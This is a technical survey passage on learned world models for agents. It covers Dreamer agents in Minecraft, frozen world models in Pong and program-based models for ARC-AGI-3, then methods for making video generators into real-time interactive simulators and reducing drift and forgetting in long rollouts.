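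DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a planned series of lessons. It received one point for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond. Hafner and colleagues ran it ten times for 100 million steps, which is about 1,400 hours at 20 steps per second, and every run found at least one diamond. The model-free agents they tested reached the iron pickaxe, the last milestone before the diamond, but never found a diamond. By the end of training, DreamerV3 still found a diamond in only 0.4% of its games.

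The task was also somewhat easier than the ordinary game. DreamerV3 could craft an item with a single command, and the researchers changed how blocks break so that it didn't have to hold a key down for long.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) removed both of these aids and the practice in the real game. Its agent, Dreamer 4, uses a mouse and keyboard and crafts through the game's menus. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid human players and did not play the real game until the final test.

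| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of data | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of human play |
| Image | 64 × 64 | 640 × 360 |
| Parameters | 200 million | 2 billion |
| Training hardware | 1 graphics processor | 256 to 1,024 Google TPU chips |
| Time limit per game | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Games with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Dreamer 4 replaces the recurrent state-space model with two transformers. One, the tokenizer, compresses frames, and the other uses diffusion to predict the next compressed frame from the last 9.6 seconds of frames and actions.

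Ordinary diffusion would be too slow for practice because it often takes 64 steps per frame, so Dreamer 4 uses four. During training, the network learns to match the result of two steps with a single step twice as large. In an early version of the model, cutting the steps from 64 to 4 without this training raised the speed from 0.8 to 9.1 frames per second. It also nearly tripled a standard measure of the distance between generated and real video, from 306 to 875. Training for large steps brought the distance back down to 329. Further changes reduced it to 57, at 21 frames per second on one graphics processor. The largest of these gains came from measuring the network's error on the clean frame instead of on the direction from noise to frame.

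In the first of three training phases, the world model learns to predict the recordings. The second phase adds a policy that imitates the human players and a network that predicts rewards for 20 tasks, such as crafting a pickaxe. The last phase freezes the world model and improves the policy on rollouts that start from recorded situations, with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation policy. During the test, the agent follows a fixed list of tasks, so it doesn't have to work out their order itself.

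Dreamer 4 found diamonds in about seven of 1,000 games (0.7%), too few to measure the rate precisely. The share of games in which an agent made an iron pickaxe is a better comparison. It was 29% for Dreamer 4 and 11% for an agent that started from Gemma 3, Google's open vision-language model, and learned to imitate the same recordings. VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video, rarely got past making sticks.

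Hafner and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the agent and found that the world model helped both as a source of features and as a place to practise. Imitation worked better when the policy started from the world model than from Gemma 3 or from scratch. Practice in rollouts then raised the success rate further, most of all for the hardest items, and made the agent faster.

People also played inside the world model and completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier *Minecraft* model. When players placed a few blocks in that earlier model, it added large structures they had never built. Dreamer 4's weak points are its short memory and its inventory screen, where items sometimes change by themselves.

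Most of the recordings didn't need action labels. Labelling only 100 of the 2,541 hours improved the model's response to actions 85% as much as labelling all of them, by one measure of image accuracy, and 100% as much by another. This matters because the internet has a great deal of video but very few records of which keys people pressed.

### Strong agents with weak world models

A high game score doesn't prove that the agent's world model is accurate. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents in *Pong*, then froze their world models and trained a new policy from scratch inside each one. The 2018 *Doom* agent learned in the same way. Scores in *Pong* run from −21 (losing every point) to 21.

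| Agent | Original policy | New policy, trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Four of the original policies won easily in the real game, and every new policy lost. Lu and colleagues trained each agent only once, but the gaps are too large and consistent to be luck. They repeated the test for four agents on all 26 Atari 100k games, leaving out DIAMOND because of the cost. The new policy did worse in 22 or 23 games for three agents, and in all 26 for STORM.

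The causes were visible when a separate *Pong* player, trained in the real game, controlled the paddle inside the frozen models. The ball vanished or turned around in mid-air, and in STORM the paddle stopped responding properly. The same models had produced consistent pictures with their original policies, which suggests that each model was reliable mainly in situations its own policy tended to reach.

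Lu and colleagues suggest that these agents never needed a reliable simulator. The agents' rollouts are variations on recent real experience, and new recordings keep correcting the model in the situations the policy currently reaches. When a new policy runs in a frozen model, the model gets no such corrections. To test this explanation, they froze the models partway through training and let the original policies continue. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was affected less, and Simulus did not get worse, so the explanation is at best partial.

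Part of the problem is that a ball of a few pixels barely affects the average error of an image. Lu and colleagues retrained the models on fixed recordings with an extra penalty for errors around the ball. With a common training method for the new policies, the penalty raised the real score by 6 to 12 points for every model except STORM's. The best score was still only −1.0, and the method requires someone to know in advance which object matters.

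Dreamer 4 also successfully trained its policy in a frozen world model. But its policy started from human play and was penalized for moving far from it, so it had little incentive to enter situations that the recordings didn't cover. The *Pong* policies had neither protection, which probably explains much of the difference in results, although Dreamer 4's model is also far larger and was trained on over a thousand times as much data.

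### World models written as programs

Since at least 2024, another kind of agent has learned games by writing their rules as a Python program, which serves as its world model. The agent is a language model that can write and run code. The program is as easy to read and correct as a hand-written engine, but the agent writes it from what it observes during play.

Researchers test these agents on ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of colours and a set of actions, but no instructions or stated goal. Each completed level earns $100\,(h/a)^2$ points, up to a cap of 115, where $h$ is the number of actions a human needed and $a$ is the number the agent used. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25 points for that level. Later levels count for more, and the final score for a game can't exceed 100.

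*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes one such system. Its world model is a program with four functions, which set up a level, apply an action, draw the resulting grid, and check whether the player has won or lost. The system replays the recorded moves through the program and compares each predicted grid with the real one. If they match, it can search the program for a winning sequence of moves without making any moves in the real game.

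Scores have risen quickly. In May 2026, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* reported an average score of 58 on the 25 public games, using OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Tycho reached 88 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then 100 with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

With Opus 4.8, Lehmann and colleagues also varied who maintained the program. The best score, 88, came when the playing agent could ask a second agent to build or repair the model at any time. When the system called for a repair automatically after every failed prediction, the programs reproduced the games much more accurately, but the score fell to 83. A program can predict every move correctly and still be wrong about the goal. Each version had only one run, so the five-point difference could be partly chance, but the more accurate programs clearly didn't produce better play.

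The newest language models no longer need an explicit world model to do well on these games. In an update that tested GPT-6.2 and recent Claude models, every version of Tycho averaged at least 98.7, including the one without a world model. Writing a program still helped the GPT-6.2 models finish in fewer actions. The cost of a run fell from about $2,986 for the perfect run with Opus 5 to about $31 with GPT-6.2 Sol less than four months later.

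All these scores come from the public games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that the designers of ARC-AGI-3 meant the public games as an easier demonstration set and keep other games private to test whether a system generalizes. The games are also unusually well suited to being modelled by a program, since the same action in the same situation always has the same result and every grid cell has one of 16 colours. Nobody has yet written a comparable program from video of a street, and the models that simulate streets still generate images directly.

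## How does a video generator become a world that responds to actions?

Many world models are adapted from video generators, which produce all the frames of a clip a few seconds long together. The end of the clip can therefore influence the beginning. If the last frames show a ball landing in a basket, the generator can adjust the earlier frames so that the ball heads there.

A simulator has to show each frame before anyone has chosen the next action, so it can't generate all the frames of a video together. To turn a video generator into a simulator, engineers have to make it produce frames in order, make each frame depend on an action, and make it fast enough for live use.

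### Generating frames in order

In a video transformer, attention lets the computation for one frame use information from other frames. In a *bidirectional* model, every frame can use every other frame, past or future. *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents CausVid, a *causal* model converted from a bidirectional one. Its frames can't use information from later parts of the video.

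CausVid generates frames in chunks of $k$. Frame $i$ may use frame $j$ only if

$$\lfloor j/k \rfloor \le \lfloor i/k \rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With chunks of three, frame 4 can use frames 0 to 5, including the one frame after it in its own chunk, but not frame 6. The model stores its intermediate results for finished chunks, so it doesn't have to recompute the past each time.

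Generating video in chunks helps neighbouring frames fit together, but it delays the response to actions. If a model generates 12 frames at a time and shows 24 per second, a key press that arrives just after a chunk has begun can't change anything for half a second.

### Feeding in the action

A pretrained generator has no input for a key press or a motor command, but engineers can reuse its other inputs. In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024), Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues built GameNGen, a simulation of *Doom*, from the image generator Stable Diffusion. They replaced the text prompt with a learned code for each key press.

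Bagchi, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Walk through Paintings*, use a different input, one that every video diffusion model has. The network always receives the current noise level, because removing heavy noise is a different task from removing the last traces. In each block $i$ of the network, a small function $F_i$ turns the noise level into numbers that scale, shift and gate the block's internal values. Their method, EgoWM, adds the action to the noise level first:

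$$(\text{scale}, \text{shift}, \text{gate})_i = F_i(Z_{\text{noise}} + Z_{\text{action}})$$

where each $Z$ is an embedding. A command such as "turn left" can then affect every block without any change to the main network. Many recent video models also compress time, so that, for example, four frames share one latent frame. EgoWM compresses the actions by the same factor, because otherwise the commands would line up with the wrong frames.

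### Forty-two milliseconds per frame

A simulator running at 24 frames per second has about 42 milliseconds to produce each frame. The generator that Yin and colleagues started from took 219 seconds to produce 128 frames, or 1.7 seconds per frame, which is about 41 times too slow.

Repeated denoising takes up most of that time. In GameNGen, one denoising step takes 10 milliseconds on a Google TPU chip, and turning the result into an image takes another 10. Valevski and colleagues measured how the number of steps affects image quality using the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares a predicted frame with the real one pixel by pixel. A higher PSNR is better, and a gain of 3 decibels means about half the squared error.

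| Denoising steps | Time per frame | Frames per second | PSNR (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 50 | 25.5 |
| 1, after distillation | 20 ms | 50 | 31.1 |
| 2 | 30 ms | 33 | 31.9 |
| 4 | 50 ms | 20 | 32.6 |
| 64 | 650 ms | 1.5 | 32.2 |

"Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines" uses four denoising steps per frame to simulate *Doom* at 20 frames per second. A general video model usually needs dozens of steps, but using more than four didn't improve the picture here. The paper suggests that four are enough because *Doom*'s images are limited in variety and the previous frames nearly determine the next one.

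**Distillation** trains a fast "student" model to imitate a slow "teacher". Yin and colleagues used it to replace a 50-step teacher with a 4-step student. In their method, distribution matching distillation, the student generates a video $\hat{x}$ and the program adds noise to it. Two diffusion networks then estimate which way to change the noisy video to make it more typical. One is the frozen teacher, which learned from real videos, and the other keeps learning from the student's own output. The student's video should move in the direction of the difference:

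$$\Delta \hat{x} \;\propto\; s_{\text{real}}(\hat{x}) - s_{\text{student}}(\hat{x})$$

For example, if the student makes every scene slightly too dark, the first network's estimate will point towards brighter images than the second's, and training on the difference will brighten the student's videos. Once the student's videos have the same distribution as real ones, the two estimates cancel out.

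The student doesn't have to copy the teacher's individual steps, so the two can have different designs. Yin and colleagues used this to train CausVid, a causal student, with a bidirectional teacher, which also reduced the build-up of errors in long videos. CausVid starts showing video after 1.3 seconds and continues at 9.4 frames per second on one GPU. A user can change the text prompt while it runs.

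Many variants have followed. *Few-Step Streaming Video Generation via Condition Shifting* (2026) lists Causal Forcing, Causal Forcing++ and Causal-rCM among them. By August 2026, Qian, Wang and colleagues could run a distilled world model at 720p and up to 20 frames per second on one graphics processor (*Matrix-Game 3.5*, 2026).

A high frame rate doesn't guarantee a quick response. *Advancing Open-source World Models* (Robbyant Team, 2026) describes LingBot-World, an open model that produces 16 frames per second with a delay of "under 1 second". At that rate, the effect of a key press could appear as many as 15 frames late, which a player would notice.

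### Where the action labels come from

Online video rarely comes with a record of anyone's actions, so the Robbyant Team got action labels in three other ways. They recorded people playing games and matched every key press to a frame. They also rendered scenes in Unreal Engine, where the software sets the camera's path and therefore records it exactly. For ordinary video, they used another program to estimate how the camera had moved. These estimates are easy to produce and can train a model to walk and look around, but they don't capture actions such as opening a door.

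Another option is to record a small amount of gameplay along with the player's actions, train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and use that network to label the rest of the video. OpenAI did this for VPT, its *Minecraft* agent. The labelling network still needs real action labels from the same kind of environment.

### Genie: actions without labels

Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) showed in *Genie* that a model can learn controls without action labels. They collected 55 million 16-second clips of 2D platform games from the internet and kept the best 6.8 million, or about 30,000 hours. Their model, Genie, has 10.7 billion parameters across three parts.

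**The video tokenizer** compresses each 160-by-90-pixel frame into codes from a set of 1,024. Its encoder also takes in the earlier frames, so the codes can carry information about movement. Bruce and colleagues trained the tokenizer first.

The latent action model learns a **latent action**, a code that stands for what happened between two frames. An encoder receives all the frames so far and the next one, and chooses one of only eight codes. A decoder must then reconstruct the next frame from the frames so far and the chosen code.

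**The dynamics model**, which has 10.1 billion parameters, predicts the next frame's codes from the earlier frames' codes and the latent actions. Using a technique called MaskGIT, it starts with all of the next frame's codes hidden, predicts them all at once, then keeps some and predicts the rest again, for 25 rounds.

The latent actions are useful because there are only eight codes. With an unlimited code, the encoder could pass the whole next frame to the decoder, which would reconstruct it perfectly, but the code would mean nothing when combined with a different picture. A choice among eight codes holds only three bits of information, while the frame consists of 43,200 numbers. The decoder can predict most of the next frame from the past, because the background keeps scrolling, a falling character keeps falling, and an enemy keeps walking, but it can't predict whether the player is about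 to jump. The three bits therefore reduce the error most if they describe the biggest common changes that the past doesn't reveal, and in a platform game those mostly come from the player's buttons.

During play, Genie discards the latent action model except for its table of eight codes. The user supplies a starting image and picks a number from 0 to 7 for each frame. Users don't know beforehand what each number does, so they have to try them out, as with the buttons on an unfamiliar controller. Bruce and colleagues found that the numbers' meanings stayed the same across starting images, even for photographs and hand-drawn sketches.

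They measured control by generating each clip twice, once with the latent actions inferred from a real video and once with random ones:

$$\Delta_t\text{PSNR} = \text{PSNR}(x_t, \hat{x}_t) - \text{PSNR}(x_t, \hat{x}'_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the real frame, $\hat{x}_t$ is the frame generated with the inferred actions, and $\hat{x}'_t$ is the frame generated with random ones. If the codes had no effect, the score would be 0. A 2.5-billion-parameter version scored 1.91 after four frames, so random actions raised the squared error by roughly 55%. When the latent action model received the tokenizer's codes instead of raw pixels, the score fell to 1.33, although the videos were slightly more realistic by a standard measure.

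This score shows only that the codes change the picture, and a code for camera shake would raise it too. Bruce and colleagues found better evidence that the codes represent a player's actions by experimenting with *CoinRun*, a platform game that Genie had almost certainly never encountered. They used the latent action model to label videos of an expert player with latent actions, then trained a policy to predict them. With only 200 labelled examples for converting latent actions into real button presses, the policy did as well as one trained on the expert's actual button presses.

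Genie ran at about one frame per second and could use only the last 16 frames, so it was far from a playable game. Google DeepMind's later Genie models run in real time.

### Latent actions outside platform games

In a street video, unpredictable changes come mainly from people walking past, moving leaves and camera shake, rather than from the agent's actions. In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) split the change between two frames into the part the agent caused and the part it didn't. The decoder has to reconstruct both. Only the next frame shows how the background will change, so that information can reach the decoder only through the latent action. For a simplified linear model, they proved that the best possible reconstruction always puts some of this background information into the latent action.

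They then tested LAPA, an existing latent action model for robots, on pairs of videos in which two different robots make the same movement. They gave the encoder a current frame showing robot A and a next frame showing robot B. If the code had contained only the movement, the decoder would have drawn robot A after the move. Instead, it drew something much closer to robot B. LAPA also uses discrete codes, so discreteness alone doesn't solve the problem.

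A few real action labels help a lot. The label for "move the arm left" is the same whatever happens in the background, so training the model to predict labels favours codes that ignore the background. Dreamer 4 also needed labels for only a small part of its *Minecraft* recordings.

Small sets of codes can also be too limited for real video. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a very large collection of YouTube videos. Models with discrete codes predicted hardly better than models with no latent action. Latent actions made of 128 continuous numbers worked much better, with added noise or a penalty on large values to keep them from encoding the whole next frame. These latent actions could represent a person walking into a room, and could make a person enter a different video.

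YouTube videos don't share one body or one controller, so the latent actions mostly described movement at a particular place in the picture. Garrido and colleagues trained a small network to convert known robot commands into latent actions. Planning this way worked nearly as well as planning with models trained on labelled robot data. But the latent actions that gave the most accurate predictions weren't always the best for planning, because very detailed latent actions are harder to infer from a command.

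The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) treats accurate reconstruction as weak evidence of control and recommends also testing whether a latent action keeps its effect when the camera or background changes. *Olaf-World* (2026) points out that nothing in the usual training makes the code for a latent action mean the same thing in different environments. Genie's codes were consistent, but all its training videos came from one type of game.

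### Recorded controls: Doom, Bleeding Edge and Quake II

Researchers who can run the game themselves can record the controls directly. For GameNGen, Valevski and colleagues trained an agent to play *Doom* and recorded it throughout its training, from random play to fairly skilled play. They then trained a model on 70 million of the recorded frames, each with its key presses. The model predicts the next frame from the last 64 frames and actions, which cover about three seconds of play.

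A single predicted frame is about as close to the real one as a heavily compressed JPEG is to its original. Ten people watched short clips of the simulation and the real game side by side and tried to pick the real one. They were right 58% of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60% for 3.2-second clips. For three-second clips taken after 5 to 10 minutes of simulated play, they did no better than chance.

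These results show that GameNGen reproduces how *Doom* looks for about three seconds. They are often taken to mean that it reproduces the game itself, but three seconds is too short to notice most errors in the game's rules. Valevski and colleagues, who knew the model's weaknesses, could often pick out the real game after a few seconds of play.

One of those weaknesses is the confusion of cause and habit described in the introduction. If the player keeps shooting at nothing, an enemy may appear. In the recordings, the agent usually shot when enemies were present, so the model had too few examples of shooting in an empty room to learn that shooting doesn't make enemies appear.

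The choice of player also affects how much of the game the training data covers. Valevski and colleagues trained a second model on random play instead of the agent's play and tested both models on recordings of human players. At a medium distance from the start, the model trained on the agent's play was clearly more accurate after three seconds (a PSNR of 20.2 against 16.5). The difference was small near the start, which random play covers well, and in distant areas, which were difficult for both models.

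Microsoft trained its World and Human Action Model (WHAM) on recordings of people playing *Bleeding Edge*, an online game for two teams of four. According to Microsoft's *Introducing Muse*, the data comprised more than a billion images and controller actions, equal to over seven years of continuous play. WHAM is an autoregressive model that treats images and actions as one long sequence of codes, predicting each code from those before it.

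Microsoft's researchers asked game creators what they would need from such a model, then tested three abilities. They tested *consistency* by giving WHAM one second of real play and the player's later controller actions, and comparing the generated video with what really happened. They tested *diversity* by checking whether repeated runs from the same start varied as much as human play does. They tested *persistency* by pasting a new character into a frame and checking whether it stayed in the generated video. The largest model could generate up to two minutes of consistent play.

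A smaller version of the model produced recognizable characters after 10,000 training updates, but the picture soon fell apart. After 100,000 updates the picture stayed stable, but the model learned how flying works, a less common part of the game, only by the millionth update.

WHAM generated the 540 codes for each image one at a time and produced about one image per second. To reach 24 frames per second, it would have needed to generate each code in less than 0.08 milliseconds. Its successor, WHAMM, uses MaskGIT to predict all the codes of an image together. A network of about 500 million parameters makes a first prediction from the last nine frames, and a second network half that size refines it several times. WHAMM produces more than 10 frames per second at twice WHAM's resolution in each direction.

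Microsoft Research's *WHAMM! Real-time world modelling of interactive environments* reports that WHAMM needed only one week of recorded play, compared with seven years for WHAM. The reduction is less impressive because WHAMM covers only part of one level of *Quake II*, while WHAM covered all seven maps of *Bleeding Edge*. Still, professional testers had played that part deliberately to produce varied data, which probably made each hour more useful. In the generated game, enemies look blurry, fights often have the wrong outcome, and the health counter is unreliable. The picture freezes if the player takes the lift at the end of the level, because the testers always stopped recording there.

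### Adding controls to a large video model

Most recent systems begin with a large pretrained video model, so they need labelled recordings only to learn the effects of actions, not what the world looks like. LingBot-World follows all the steps described above. The Robbyant Team started from Wan2.2, an open video generator, and trained it on clips that grew from 5 seconds to 60. They then froze the main network and trained only small added layers that feed in key presses and camera rotation, because labelled data was scarce and training the whole network on it could have damaged the picture quality. Finally, they made the model causal and distilled it.

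Standard image scores are a poor measure of how well such a model follows actions. Bagchi and colleagues instead track the outlines of objects such as walls and furniture in both the real and the predicted video, and measure how much the outlines overlap. They adapted three video models and compared them with Navigation World Models, an earlier system built for the purpose. After 16 frames of robot navigation, the earlier system scored 33 and the adapted models scored between 48 and 55. Stable Video Diffusion, the oldest of the three, scored highest even though its images were the least like the real ones. It doesn't compress time, which may have made it easier to match each action to its frame.

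In *Most of the Way There*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much action data a strong video model needs. Their system, Dianjing, keeps all 33 billion parameters of the video generator MiniMax H3 frozen and adds 114 million trainable ones (0.34% of the model). They trained it on about 65 hours of video of two types of two-armed robot. Like EgoWM, it feeds in actions alongside the noise level.

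They evaluated it on WorldOracle, a benchmark that compares a predicted video with what the real robot did when it received the same commands. The score combines whether objects end up in the right state, whether the area around the contact looks right, and whether the interaction happens in the right place. Adding one component at a time gave these averages on 47 validation episodes:

| Version | Average score |
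|---|---|
| MiniMax H3 without changes | 24.5 |
| + training on robot video, without actions | 38.7 |
| + robot commands | 52.7 |
| + more training at high noise levels | 61.2 |
| + end of each chunk passed on to the next | 63.3 |

Robot video alone raised the score by 14 points, because the model learned what these robots typically do. Adding the commands raised it by another 14. The gain was largest, from 38 to 64, when a learned policy, rather than a person, had controlled the robot. A policy's movements may be harder to guess from the scene, which would make the commands more important.

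Diffusion models settle layout and motion while the image is still very noisy, and add fine detail later. H3 could already draw the detail, so Wang and colleagues moved more than half of the training to the noisiest stage, where the model determines whether the gripper touches the object. This brought a further gain without adding any parts to the model, whereas other ways of feeding in the actions, such as drawing the arm's path on the image, brought no consistent improvement.

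On the official test, Dianjing scored 73.5 on ordinary tasks with the first robot, about the same as GE-Sim 2.0, which used more than 1,000 hours of robot data. With the second robot, Dianjing scored 70.7 and GE-Sim 2.0 scored 63.0. DreamDojo, trained on 44,700 hours of mostly human video, scored 52.2 with the first robot and 51.1 with the second. In one validation example, the real robot hung up a towel. Dianjing predicted this, while GE-Sim 2.0 predicted the arm movements correctly but left the towel on the table.

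The 65 hours don't include the enormous amount of video used to train H3, and the rival systems used older base models with at most 14 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues didn't try their method on a smaller model, so part of Dianjing's lead may come from H3. The training and test videos also came from the same two types of robot. Still, the result shows that a few dozen hours of recordings can be enough to add useful controls for a particular robot to a strong video model.

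However, Dianjing is not a live simulator, because it generates video in chunks of 124 frames and needs all the commands for each chunk in advance. It can replay recorded commands, but a policy that reacts to each new image would need a causal version. Its scores also fall on longer tasks, to 56.4 and 54.8, as mistakes in one chunk carry over into the next.

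## Why do generated worlds drift and forget, and how far has this been fixed?

Dianjing's lower scores on longer tasks are an example of **drift**, in which errors compound and gradually degrade the picture, the geometry or the response to actions. Another problem is **forgetting**, in which a place changes after it leaves the view. For example, a player sees a red door, turns away, then turns back and finds a window. Unlike drift, which can ruin a world even while the player looks at a single wall, forgetting shows up only when the player looks at a place again, and every frame along the way may look perfect.

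### The arithmetic of drift

Suppose that each new frame keeps the scene right with probability 0.999, and that one wrong frame ruins the world. At 24 frames per second a minute has 1,440 frames, so the chance of lasting a minute is

$$0.999^{1440} \approx 0.24$$

The chance of lasting ten minutes is less than one in a million. To have a 50% chance of lasting an hour, the model would have to get no more than about one frame in 125,000 wrong.

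This calculation treats errors as independent and permanent. In real models, how likely a frame is to go wrong depends on what came before it, and some errors can be undone.

A bad frame makes later frames more likely to be bad, because the model uses it to generate them. *Clean Forcing* (Wang, Shin and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard result that total error over $K$ chunks of video can grow with $K^2$ instead of $K$. Suppose each chunk has a 0.1% chance of introducing the first error, and every chunk after that error is also bad. A 100-chunk video will then contain about five bad chunks on average, compared with 0.1 if each error affected only its own chunk.

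But a model can sometimes recover. *LongForcing* (2026) describes a rollout as moving between a good and a degraded condition. If a good step turns bad with constant probability $a$ and a bad one recovers with constant probability $\eta$, the long-run share of bad steps is $a/(a+\eta)$. With $a = 0.001$ and no recovery, the world eventually degrades permanently. With the same $a$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the long-run share of bad steps is only about 9%. So a model that can recover from small errors doesn't need nearly perfect frames to run for hours.

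### Trained on real frames, run on generated ones

In ordinary training, a model predicts each frame from real earlier frames, but in a rollout it predicts from its own output, which differs slightly from anything in the training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *HiAR* (2026) lists the visible results as oversaturated colours, repeated movements, and content that drifts from the original scene.

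In Clean Forcing, Wang and colleagues measured how much error a drifted history causes. They had the model predict the next denoising direction for a partly denoised chunk twice, once with a clean history and once with a drifted one. They repeated this with different random noise, and about 95% of the difference between the two predictions was the same every time. Drift is therefore mostly a consistent error, which a network can learn to correct.

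### Teaching a model to recover

The simplest remedy is to add noise to the past frames during training, so that the model learns not to rely on every detail in them. Valevski and colleagues did this to keep their simulated *Doom* stable for several minutes. The method adds little computation, but the noise hides correct details along with wrong ones.

*Self Forcing*, a 2025 method, trains the model on its own rollouts. The model generates a clip in chunks, each from its earlier output, and a teacher model corrects the result using the distribution matching described in the previous section. Training therefore includes the kinds of errors that occur when the model is used.

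Clean Forcing is an alternative that needs less compute. It leaves the video model frozen and trains a correction, with 0.4% as many parameters, to turn the model's prediction from a drifted history into the one it would make from a clean history. The clean histories can be five-second clips that the same model generates in one go. Training takes about a day on one GPU and doesn't slow the model down afterwards.

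Wang and colleagues compared these methods on 50-second videos. They measured drift as the image-quality score of the first fifth of the video minus the score of the whole video, so 0 means no decline.

| Model | Drift |
|---|---|
| Base model | 11.3 |
| Base model, with noise added to past frames only during generation | 12.1 |
| Base model with Clean Forcing, no real video | 1.7 |
| Base model with Clean Forcing, 40 real clips | −0.2 |
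| Self Forcing | 1.1 |
| SkyReels-V2 | 1.0 |

Adding noise only during generation didn't help. The base model and SkyReels-V2 had both trained with noisy past frames, but the base model had adapted to them on only 300 clips, while SkyReels-V2 had large-scale training. Noise is apparently not enough without a lot of training.

The drift score also misses some problems. Self Forcing scores well, but its colours shift late in the video, and people preferred the version of Clean Forcing with real clips in 84% of comparisons. A frozen picture would score well too, and *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) notes that HiAR's videos were stable but barely moved. It also reports less quality loss over 30 seconds than Self Forcing (1.38 against 2.21).

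Self Forcing normally trains on rollouts of about five seconds, so it never corrects errors that first appear after 15 seconds. *LongForcing* extends the training rollouts to 20 seconds, using a teacher also trained on longer videos. This cut a drift score at 59 seconds from 67 to 32. In an interactive model, a strict measure of how accurately the video followed the user's actions over a minute rose from 43 to 85. Longer rollouts didn't always help, since training on 10-second rollouts gave worse results than 5-second ones on several measures. The method doesn't slow generation, but training the interactive teacher took 256 GPUs. The paper's snapshots from rollouts of up to 24 hours show that the picture can remain recognizable for that long, but they don't test whether places stayed the same.

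An independent test gave less favourable results. In *WorldProbe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent steer the camera through worlds generated by ten interactive models for up to three minutes, although the average rollout lasted less than one minute. Newer models generally decayed more slowly. On a 10-point scale for picture content, LingBot-World lost about 1.6 points per minute and its successor 0.9. But image quality fell fastest in ABot-World, even though *ABot-World-0* (2026) describes training it with LongForcing.

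Another approach is to make each prediction easier, so that less error compounds. Most tokenizers learn only to reconstruct images, and their latent states can be hard to predict. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, Scardecchia and Yang (2026) gave a tokenizer additional training tasks, such as predicting the next latent state from the current one and the action. They also let its decoder use a past frame, so that each latent state had less to store. On robot videos, this reduced errors by 15–24% in long rollouts and unfamiliar situations. The drawback is that the world model has to learn the new latent states.

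### Remembering a place

A model that doesn't drift can still forget everything outside its context window, the stretch of recent video that it can use. GameNGen's window was about three seconds. A longer window lets a model remember more but takes more computation. Even if the model caches its results for old frames, as CausVid does, every new frame has to draw on the whole cache. World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) estimates that an hour of 4K video at 60 frames per second would require well over 100 million tokens, the units of data that a transformer processes.

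Developers therefore keep only part of the past or compress it. The robot model in *WALL-SS* (X Square Robot Team, 2026) stores recent frames in detail and older ones more coarsely, along with the actions that produced them, and always keeps the first frame. It can produce coherent rollouts about a minute long using a fixed amount of memory. LongLive, a video model, keeps a window of recent frames and permanently stores a few from the start. In LongForcing's 30-second comparison, it scored 82.8 for overall quality, against 81.5 for Self Forcing, though LongLive was also trained specifically for long videos. *Recency Forcing* (2026) found that the permanent frames made LongLive's videos repetitive.

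RTFM, a real-time model from World Labs that runs on a single H100 GPU, stores each frame with the position and direction of the camera. To generate a new view, it retrieves frames from nearby and uses only those as context, so the work per frame doesn't grow with the size of the explored world. World Labs says the world "will never be forgotten", but gives no measurements of this in its announcement and leaves worlds with moving things to future work.

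*Memorizon* (2026) measures the benefit of retrieval. Its model looks up old frames whose camera views overlap with the new one. On every set of test videos, it redrew revisited places more consistently than a model that could use only recent frames. Extending the training videos from 100 to 400 seconds made each training step only 12% slower, but memory stopped improving once the videos were longer than 200 seconds. Retrieval also lowered image quality, because the model trained with real retrieved frames but retrieves generated ones in use. This is another case of exposure bias, so errors in old frames can reappear in new ones.

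A model also needs training examples that return to a place. *Advancing Open-source World Models* describes how the Robbyant Team rendered camera paths that loop and look backward to train LingBot-World.

These methods have not solved the problem. WorldProbe found that after the camera made a simple trip away and back, models might keep the rough layout of a place but lose its textures. When the camera returned from a new direction, the models often generated a completely different scene. Some of the tested models, including Matrix-Game 3.0, already retrieve old frames to match the camera view.

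### Storing the world instead of pictures of it

A stored frame shows only one side of a place at one moment, whereas a 3D model can supply any view of the place, and a program can update the model even while the place is out of view. *Beyond Pixel Histories* (Garcin, Walker and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system, PERSIST, for a game similar to *Minecraft*. One network predicts how a grid of 48 × 48 × 48 blocks around the player will change, a second predicts the camera's movement, and a third turns the visible blocks into an image.

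They compared it with two models that remember only images, Oasis and WorldMem, trained on the same recordings. The table shows the Fréchet video distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated videos are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

| Model | Memory | 200 frames | 400 frames | 600 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasis | Recent frames | 409 | 687 | 875 |
| WorldMem | Retrieved frames | 358 | – | – |
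| PERSIST | 3D grid | 129 | 141 | 148 |

PERSIST outperformed WorldMem even though it started with one real frame and WorldMem started with 400 in its memory. PERSIST's 3D grid also reduced drift, because it stayed coherent for thousands of steps and the image network could use it to recover from drawing errors. But 600 frames is only 25 seconds of video, and people rated PERSIST's videos 2.6 out of 5 on average. PERSIST also needs 3D data from the game for training, covers only a limited area, and doesn't run in real time.

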